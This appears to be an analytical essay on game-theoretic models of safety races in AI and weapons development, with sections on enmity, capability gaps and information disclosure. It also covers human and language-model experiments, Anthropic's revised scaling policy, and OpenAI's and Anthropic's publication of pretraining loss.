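Suppose enmity, η, is 0.9 and the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by a gap, Δ, of 0.3. If both chose complete safety, the leader would win and nothing would go wrong, with the leader scoring 1 and the laggard 0.1. But the laggard could take the lead by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would raise its score to nearly 0.7. The leader would then have to cut its own safety, starting a cycle of cuts.

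Competitors stop undercutting each other's safety when overtaking is no longer worthwhile. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can win only by going below s − Δ, so a win is worth at most s − Δ. Losing is worth (1 − η)s. The laggard prefers to lose when s − Δ is no more than (1 − η)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses Δ/η, or 0.33, the highest safety level at which it can stay in front. The laggard chooses (1 − η)Δ/η, or 0.03, which brings its performance almost level with the leader's and stops the leader from being any safer. The two choices approach these levels as decisiveness, m, grows without limit. The laggard has a reason to stay this close as long as luck gives it some chance of winning. The leader wins and has a 67% chance of causing a disaster.

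| Gap in capability (Δ) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0% |

Both sides lose by racing. At a gap of 0.3, the leader scores 0.33 instead of 1 and the laggard 0.03 instead of 0.1, even though the same side wins as if neither had cut safety. The risk disappears once the gap is as large as the enmity, η, because the laggard would then rather lose in complete safety than win recklessly. If enmity were only 0.3, a gap of 0.3 would be enough.

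Because real competitors do not choose the gap in capability between them, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in skill tend to outweigh what a team could gain by taking risks, and disaster becomes less likely. Since the technology largely fixes μ, they suggest steering research towards approaches in which carelessness adds little speed. They also recommend reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

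### Equal rivals and luck

The case of two equally capable rivals shows what luck does. Suppose both have safety s, so each wins half the time, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. When it wins, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/2 on average. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, the slope near parity in the contest formula given earlier. Winning safely instead of losing is worth s − (1 − η)s, which is ηs, so the cut brings a gain of mηsε/4. The rivals stop cutting when the cost equals the gain:

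s = 2/(ηm), or 1 if 2/(ηm) is greater than 1

| Decisiveness (m), with η = 0.9 | Safety of each side | Risk of disaster | Expected score of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 78% | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.02 |

Neither side gains an advantage from these cuts, because each still wins half the time, as it would if both were perfectly safe. Halving enmity to 0.45 would lower the risk at m = 5 from 56% to 11%. It would help less in a more decisive race with m = 10, where the risk would still be 56% even with enmity halved.

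When the rivals differ in capability and luck also matters, the equations have no simple solution but can be solved numerically. At m = 10, η = 0.9 and a capability gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.38 and the laggard about 0.18. Both are more careful than they would be if the better performer always won. But the laggard, who is more reckless, now wins 28% of the time, and the risk of disaster is 68%, almost the same as before.

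### How carelessness spreads, and caution too

In this model, a competitor has two reasons to cut safety when its rival does. The rival is now faster, so the competitor is less likely to win unless it speeds up too. The rival is also more dangerous, so its victory would be worse for everyone and the competitor has more reason to prevent it. A competitor that cares about avoiding disaster can therefore cut its own safety to keep a more careless rival from winning.

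Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, a race between two democracies will be relatively safe. They also expect a democracy facing an autocracy to choose a lower safety level than it would against another democracy, because it is responding to the autocracy's lower level.

A competitor that commits to more safety can also lead its rival to be safer. At m = 10 and η = 0.9, equal rivals settle at a safety level of 0.22. If one could bind itself to 0.5 before the other chose, the other's best reply would be to raise its own safety to about 0.41, and the risk of disaster would fall from 78% to 57%. The competitor that bound itself would win only 28% of the time, but its expected score would rise from 0.12 to 0.17 because whoever won would be much less likely to cause a disaster. The commitment has to be binding, because once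 the rival had settled at 0.41, the first competitor would do better to lower its safety to about 0.34.

### Why a wider gap can raise the risk

In the basic model, a wide gap between competitors reduces the danger when the better performer is sure to win. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a different result by modeling a race that unfolds over time. Each of two states has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and may move up a level by chance in each period. A state can deploy the strongest version of the technology that its knowledge allows, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. At lower levels, the strongest available version carries the most risk.

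In one numerical example, a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys at the limit of its knowledge and a 1% chance if it stays one level below. A laggard at level 1 has only the basic version, which carries an 11% chance of disaster. If it catches up to level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% chance. Catching up therefore makes the laggard less dangerous, provided it was going to deploy anyway.

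A laggard decides whether to deploy while behind based on its enmity toward the leader and how well the basic version of the technology works. It waits if it can live with defeat or if the basic version is unlikely to work, and in that case a race with a clear leader is safer than a tie. If defeat would be terrible and the basic version has a fair chance of working, the laggard gambles. The leader may then take more risk too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating.

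The two models treat ignorance differently. In the basic model, a weak competitor can be perfectly safe if it accepts being slow. In the dynamic model, safety comes from knowledge that the laggard has not yet acquired, so anything it deploys now is dangerous. The dynamic model also lets a laggard win while still behind, because its chance of success with a given version does not depend on how much the leader knows. Stafford and colleagues call this assumption crucial. It fits weapons that a state can use before mastering them, such as cyberweapons, better than it fits contests in which only the best system counts.

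Stafford and colleagues think an outside government may do better to reduce enmity between the competitors than to help the laggard catch up or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against treating their result as a general case for either of those last two policies. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk, but a wider gap can raise or lower it.

Research that makes the technology safer can also make disaster either more or less likely. In another example, enmity is 0.3 and the strongest version starts with a risk just above 20%. That deters both states from using it, so they deploy only a weaker version, and only if they draw level. If researchers reduce the risk to just below 17%, both states deploy the strongest version they have at every stage, and disaster becomes more likely overall. Further safety improvements then make it less likely. Economists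 call this risk compensation, as when drivers speed up because their brakes are better. It matters less between bitter rivals, who may already be using their most dangerous versions, so any improvement in safety helps.

### Does safety always cost speed?

All these models assume a trade-off between safety and performance. In the basic model, each unit of safety given up adds one unit of performance. Sometimes the trade-off is real. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. This made the defence quicker and more certain, but Eisenhower knew that it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

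In other cases the two goals overlap. A weapon that fails unpredictably is dangerous to its owner and of little use in battle. Stafford and colleagues accept that the most competitive design may also be the safest in some respects, and claim only that serious trade-offs are common enough to study. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work as showing that investments in safety and research progress can complement each other.

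The risk depends heavily on how much performance rivals give up for safety. If each unit of safety reduces performance by only c units, the safety level of equal rivals becomes 2/(ηmc), up to a maximum of 1. Halving c from the value in the basic model lowers the risk at m = 5 and η = 0.9 from 56% to 11%, the same improvement as halving enmity. If safety doesn't reduce speed at all, rivals have no competitive reason to cut it.

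Anthropic (2026), the American company behind the Claude models, reported that in May 2025 it had been able to adopt stricter safeguards on its own and "at reasonable costs". These were mainly intended to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and they included programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The company was much less hopeful about the safeguards future models might need. It cited a report on protecting models from theft by the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

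If Anthropic is right, the first safety precautions are cheap, but the last ones may be more than any single company can manage. Competition would mostly preserve the cheap precautions and erode the expensive ones, so the risk would depend on which kind prevents the worst disasters. This is Anthropic's account of its own costs, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

### A race played by people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when going faster means being less safe. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Players competed in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least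 five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

Choosing Unsafe was faster but risked a setback at the end of the race, in which a player who had won or tied for first place lost everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 45% chance of a setback.

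The payoffs reward a player for being slightly less careful than the other. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect to earn 99 units on average. The laggard in the basic model cuts safety for the same reason.

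Players chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Contrary to what the researchers had predicted, players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not influence how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its higher rate is harder to interpret because South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in Unsafe choices was not significant after accounting for nationality and other characteristics.

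The opponent's choices did predict a player's own. After an opponent had chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. This fits the theory's claim that carelessness spreads, although the players may have been copying or retaliating rather than calculating.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment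 would need to confirm them.

People also responded much less to risk than the payoffs would imply. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population whose members copy successful strategies. When success strongly influenced which strategies were copied, the population chose Unsafe 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. The simulation came closest to the human results when success had little influence and random error was common. If real decision-makers are similar, harsher consequences for careless competitors may change their behaviour less than the models predict.

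### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game, and recorded 60 sequences of play from each. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time. The rate was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models. The human rate was 56%.

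A model could come close to the human average and still play differently from people. The researchers identified eleven common patterns in the sequences of choices. People used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano followed just three, all mostly safe, in 95% of its races. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted no common pattern. The opponent's last move best predicted the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap in progress best predicted it for GPT-5-nano. Of these models, Claude Opus 5 played most like someone who calculates the payoffs, choosing Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

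Falling behind had no consistent effect either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time whatever its position. When the prompt described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, GPT-5-nano instead chose Unsafe most often when it was leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal is a side effect of the game's rules, since a player that often chooses Unsafe moves faster and so is more likely to be leading.

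The prompt affected the models' choices more than the race did. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven larger models may have understood the game better, but nobody tested them in the same way. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how AI companies behave. It is more useful as a warning to anyone who plans to let such models make competitive decisions, because two models with the same instructions may take very different risks.

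Neither experiment included a shared disaster. Only the winner could suffer the setback, and the loser kept the earnings from each round regardless. A player could therefore lose the prize to a reckless opponent but could not otherwise be harmed by one. This removes one of the two reasons for matching a rival's carelessness, the wish to stop a dangerous rival from winning. It also removes any concern about harming others. People might be more or less careful if everyone stood to lose.

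In some races, a failure harms only the state that deploys the technology. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the United States' hurried switch to faster military aircraft during the Second World War, when flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Their main results still hold in such races, so the experiments are relevant to part of the theory. But the experiments leave out harm to other states, which is what makes AI and biological weapons unusual.

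### What AI developers have done

Anthropic is the clearest documented case of an AI developer loosening a safety promise because of competition. In September 2023 the company published a voluntary policy that called for stronger safeguards on more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In terms of the basic model, it promised a minimum level of safety whatever its rivals did.

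The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. An appendix adds promises that depend on competitors. In it, Anthropic aims to follow the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Version 3.4, dated July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

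Anthropic described the reason as a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

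This reasoning closely matches the basic model, in which a competitor lowers its safety partly because a careless rival's victory would be bad for everyone. Other developers seem to see the problem similarly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

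In its post announcing the change, Anthropic gave other reasons besides competition. It said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial had also been inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. A promise to pause at a threshold is hard to keep or enforce if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

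Anthropic may have had less flattering motives than those stated in its policy. A week before the change, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits. Enterprise AI World reported in its headline that the change came amid threats from the US Department of Defense. A company that wanted more freedom for any of these reasons would still find it convenient to blame its competitors, so Anthropic's own explanation cannot establish how much competition mattered.

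Anthropic's decision to rewrite its promise to pause is good evidence that a developer will give up a promise of restraint when it does not expect others to make the same one. It is much weaker evidence of rushing, because a promise to pause in the future is different from the care a developer takes with a model today. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, having to pause while others moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". Nothing in these documents shows the company skipping a test or releasing a model early to beat a rival. Nobody knows whether it would have paused, because it rewrote the promise before having to act on it.

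Earlier in the policy's history, some companies moved toward greater caution instead. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", in which one company's safeguards would encourage others to adopt their own. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published broadly similar ones, and some companies later added comparable filters against biological weapons. This is consistent with the basic model, in which a competitor's best response to a more careful rival is to be more careful itself. But the other companies may have been responding to governments or public opinion rather than to Anthropic.

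To prove that competition makes developers rush, researchers would need to know what each developer did before releasing a model and what it would have done without close rivals. They could check, for instance, whether a company shortens its safety tests after a competitor announces a release. Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. The company writes these reports itself and can remove sensitive details, though outside experts must sometimes review them. A series of such reports from several developers would still come closer to measuring their safety levels than promises do.

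## What rivals know about each other

The basic model assumes that each competitor knows how capable the other is. Real competitors seldom do, because states hide weapons programmes and companies say little about models they have not released. Models of races in existing weapons tend to support the view that better information makes a race safer. War harms both sides, so two states that agree on who would win can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If both overrate their own strength, no such settlement may exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Wittman and by Reed in which better information about a rival's strength tends to lower the risk of war.

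Knowing a rival's strength can help prevent a war that neither side wants, because misjudging that strength can start one. In a race to invent a dangerous technology, however, Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals can increase the risk of an accident. They call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for information that does harm by spreading. The two results are compatible because accidents in such a race come from haste, and a competitor that judges its rival correctly may still have good reason to hurry.

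### Three states of knowledge

Both papers compare three cases. In all of them, each competitor's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and everyone knows μ. The cases differ in what a competitor can take into account when it chooses its safety level.

With no information, competitors do not know even their own capability, so they all choose the same safety level. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because teams knew their budgets and staff but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

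With private information, each competitor knows its own capability but not its rival's. A strong competitor expects to win anyway, so it can be careful, while a weak one can hope to win only by taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this the most realistic case, since states guard such programmes closely.

When information is public, everyone knows how capable both competitors are, and only the gap between them matters. A strong competitor will be reckless if its rival is just as strong, and a weak one may give up if its rival is far ahead.

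The formulas below apply when the better performer always wins. In them, x is the winner's capability, Δ is the gap in capability, and safety can never exceed 1.

| Information | Winner's safety | Most dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(2η) | Capabilities vary little |
| Private | x/(1 + η) | Both competitors are weak |
| Public | Δ/η | The competitors are close |

### Where the formulas come from

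The first two formulas, like the safety level of equal rivals in the basic model, come from setting the loss from a small cut in safety, ε, equal to the gain. The loss is ε times the chance of winning, and the gain is ηs times the extra chance of winning.

With no information, a competitor wins half the time, so cutting safety by ε lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The cut also raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, which adds εηs/μ to its expected payoff. The loss and the gain are equal when the safety level s is μ/(2η).

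With private information, the more capable competitor wins, so a competitor with capability x wins with probability x/μ. Cutting safety by ε lowers its expected payoff by εx/μ. If everyone follows the formula in the table, each extra unit of capability adds only η/(1 + η) to performance, because the rest goes into safety. A cut of ε is then enough to overtake rivals who are up to ε(1 + η)/η more capable. This raises the chance of winning by ε(1 + η)/(ημ), which adds ε(1 + η)s/μ to the expected payoff. The loss and gain are equal when s = x/(1 + η), which matches the formula.

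The public formula is the leader's choice in the basic model, which is to be only as safe as it can be without tempting the laggard to overtake.

The overall risk is the average over all possible pairs of competitors. When η is 0.9 and information is private, the winner's capability at μ = 1 averages two-thirds, so its safety averages 0.67/1.9, or 0.35, and the risk is 65%. At μ = 2, any competitor with a capability of at least 1.9 is completely safe. Both competitors fall short of 1.9 in about 90% of races, and the risk in those races averages one-third, so the overall risk is 30%.

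With public information, a gap of Δ has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ². Averaging the risk, 1 − Δ/0.9, over all gaps below 0.9 gives 0.9/μ − 0.27/μ² when μ is at least 0.9. This is 63% at μ = 1 and 38% at μ = 2.

| Spread of capabilities (μ) | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
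| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

### Why disclosure can help or harm

Disclosing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, as two pairs of competitors with μ = 2 show. In the first pair, the capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each competitor knows only its own capability, the leader is completely safe and there is no risk. If they learn that the gap is only 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.11 and the risk rises to 89%. In the second pair, the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.1. If each knows only its own, the leader worries that its rival might be equally capable, so it chooses a safety level of 0.53 and runs a 47% risk. If both know that the gap is 0.9, the laggard has no reason to try to catch up and there is no risk.

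Which effect is larger depends on how much capabilities vary. Private information is dangerous when both competitors are weak, and public information is dangerous when their capabilities are close. As the spread of capabilities widens, the chance that both are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk under private information to a quarter, but the risk under public information only to a little over half.

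The number of competitors matters for the same reason. With μ = 8 and η = 0.9, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a public risk of 11% with two teams and 24% with five, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability in a larger field. The private risk falls from 1.9% to 1.0%, because a larger field is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams. When capabilities vary little, however, extra teams raise the private risk too.

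A race in which competitors know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own, and is usually much safer. At μ = 1, competitors who know nothing choose a safety level of 0.56, while even the strongest possible competitor chooses only 0.53 if it knows its own strength. Strong competitors who know they are strong use part of their advantage to be safer, which brings everyone's performance closer together. Giving up 0.01 of safety then raises a competitor's chance of winning by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1 point when competitors know nothing. This result has little practical use because competitors can't be made to forget how capable they are.

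### When luck plays a part

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the argument against disclosure is weaker when luck can decide the race. In their main example, with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) is above about 6 and safer when it is below.

A fall in decisiveness affects the risk in two ways. Weaker competitors, who tend to be more careless, win more often, but cutting corners also gives less of an advantage, so competitors become more careful. With public information, closely matched rivals become much more careful, because they were cutting the most corners. Equal rivals double their safety from 0.22 to 0.44 when decisiveness (m) falls from 10 to 5. With private information, a competitor does not know how strong its rival is, and a small cut in safety would make little difference against most possible rivals. It therefore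 raises its safety more slowly as decisiveness falls, while weaker competitors win more often by luck.

The value of 6 is not a general threshold. With the same η and μ, the two cases are tied at 49% when the better performer always wins, so in this example disclosure does harm only in a race that is fairly decisive but still depends partly on luck. At μ = 1, private information is riskier even without luck. To use this result, a government would have to estimate the decisiveness of the race, the enmity and the spread of capabilities. Nobody can measure any of these well, so the models show that disclosure can be hazardous but are little help in deciding when it is.

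Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when both enmity and the spread of capabilities are low, and to keep it secret when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust rivals may need to reach an agreement.

### Four cases from the nuclear age

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, one for each combination of information and gap.

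| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's bomb: low risk | The missile gap: high risk |
| Public information | Sputnik and the space race: high risk | The Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The "missile gap" was an American belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a state will take risks if it thinks it is behind but cannot see its rival's true capability.

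The American missile build-up fits the model poorly. In the model's private-information case, a competitor's safety depends on its own capability, and nobody holds false beliefs about the range of rivals it might face. But a bluff misled the Americans about Soviet strength, and the model does not include bluffing. The Americans also went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after they knew they were ahead, so fear of being behind cannot explain most of the build-up. The evidence also concerns how many missiles the United States built, not whether it built them carelessly. Under Jennings's definitions, much of this period would count as a possible quantitative race.

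Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is a better example. Before the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, each side knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After the launch, he sped up the delayed American programme. An American launch failed in December, and the United States reached orbit in January 1958. Learning that a rival was close led to haste, and perhaps to the failed launch. But a failed satellite launch endangers few people beyond those who attempt it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less risky than many other races.

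The first two cases also involve the same two states in the same month. The gap between them counts as large and hidden for missiles but small and public for satellites. Cases can be classified so freely that it would be hard to find one that contradicted the model.

South Africa began a secret nuclear weapons programme in 1971, assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, before dismantling them all. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first a thermonuclear weapon, but it was a fission bomb. They argue that secrecy kept rivals from racing against South Africa. That is plausible, but the gap between South Africa and those rivals doesn't seem to have been small. The rivals they name are the two superpowers, which had built such weapons decades earlier and had no reason to race South Africa for one. In the private-information case, both sides know they are in a race, but South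 Africa's secrecy may have worked because there was no race to join.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most states stay out of the race because they can see how far behind they are. But they also mention this help and the threat of international retaliation, either of which could explain the same restraint. Two of their examples, Argentina and Brazil, do not fit this argument. Both had the technical ability to build a bomb, and Huntington described the balance of military power between them as a key element of South American politics. If their capabilities were public, the model implies that they would have raced recklessly, yet neither built a bomb.

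These cases show how the model might apply to history, but they do not test it. A test would need a rule for choosing cases and a measure of each competitor's safety. Researchers would also have to classify what competitors knew about each other and the gap between them before looking at what happened. Sputnik gives the model some support, and the other three cases give it very little.

### Knowing when a rival speeds up

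In the models so far, each competitor chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to what it learns later. If competitors can keep watching each other, one can hold back for as long as its rival does and speed up if the rival cheats.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety research does. In one version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys a new system. A firm that stops pacing can then race unseen for the length of the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

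Whether pacing can survive this temptation depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, firms will not pace, however short the lag is. If it is high enough, they can pace however long the lag is, because racing is unattractive even to a firm that will not face retaliation. In between, pacing can last only if the lag is short. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples gives figures for profit, discounting and safety. With those figures, and a hazard that is the same at every distance beyond the safety research, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long.

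Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside companies. Openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at any lag, so two firms that expect each other to race can still end up racing.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that a modest improvement in detection can even do harm. In its model, a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. Each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If confirmation is slow, waiting for it is dangerous, so a firm that moderately trusts its rival may stop without it. Somewhat faster detection makes waiting less dangerous, so both may wait and neither stops. Stopping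 early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still, because a firm that stops can then count on its rival to notice and follow almost at once.

Together, these models suggest that disclosure can provoke haste if it shows that a rival is close, but can support restraint if it shows that the rival has not sped up. In practice, a single set of figures may show both.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

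In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki conceded that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he judged that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

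Outsiders learned a good deal about how fast pretraining was improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The data also covered an internal model, and Fudenberg and Koh recommend this kind of early disclosure.

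One company's disclosure may encourage others to disclose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" On 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that laboratories rarely share such data and describing the disclosure as "responding in kind".

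Armstrong and colleagues' result implies that these publications would be dangerous if they showed two close rivals how close they were. They probably reveal less than that, because OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own codebase, and another company cannot easily place its models on the same scale. The other company learns more about how fast OpenAI is improving than about the gap between them, and pacing requires firms to observe speed. But news of a sevenfold acceleration could alarm a rival and make it hurry. It is too early to know whether either company has changed its plans because of the other's figures.

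The figures also leave room to cheat, because pretraining loss does not reflect later training, such as teaching a model to write code or solve scientific problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same loss and found that their scores on an index of capabilities still rose over time, at about 52% of the rate for the leading open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a company could keep its published loss steady and still advance about half as fast as before.

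More detailed disclosure may also help rivals catch up, a risk that all these models leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disclosure reveals the gap between competitors but never changes it. If disclosure also helps a laggard catch up, it can create the close race in which public information is most dangerous.

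An evaluator that sees the evidence but publishes only its conclusions avoids much of that problem, if rivals trust its judgement. It can also be quick. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's October position within weeks, on 5 November. But such reports could support pacing only if they kept coming from every serious competitor, including one that had decided to break away and so had the strongest reason to stop publishing.

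## When the disaster falls on everyone

In the basic model, the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. But losers can also cause harm, for example by letting a pathogen escape from a laboratory or losing control of an AI system during testing. The source of the danger matters because a competitor can reduce the danger only if its own work creates some of it or its restraint makes others more careful.

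### When the loser is dangerous too

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the basic model to races in which the loser's tests also carry risk. They give the winner's safety level a weight of γ (gamma), between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. The chance of avoiding disaster is then

γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

The model is the same as the basic model when γ is 1, and both competitors matter equally when γ is 0.5. In each of the three information cases, the risk of disaster rises as γ falls, for two reasons.

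One reason is free riding. When γ is below 1, part of the benefit of a competitor's caution arrives only if its rival wins, and a bitter competitor puts little value on that outcome. For two equal rivals who know each other's capability, the calculation used for the basic model now gives a safety level of

s = 2[1 − η(1 − γ)]/(ηm), or 1 if that is greater than 1

With enmity (η) at 0.9 and decisiveness (m) at 5, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces each side's safety from 0.44 to 0.24 and raises the risk of disaster from 56% to 76%. Since the two rivals are equally careful, the whole increase comes from free riding. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a similar pattern in pollution control. Since 1985, states have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides, which the researchers attribute to each state keeping more of the benefit of its own sulphur cuts.

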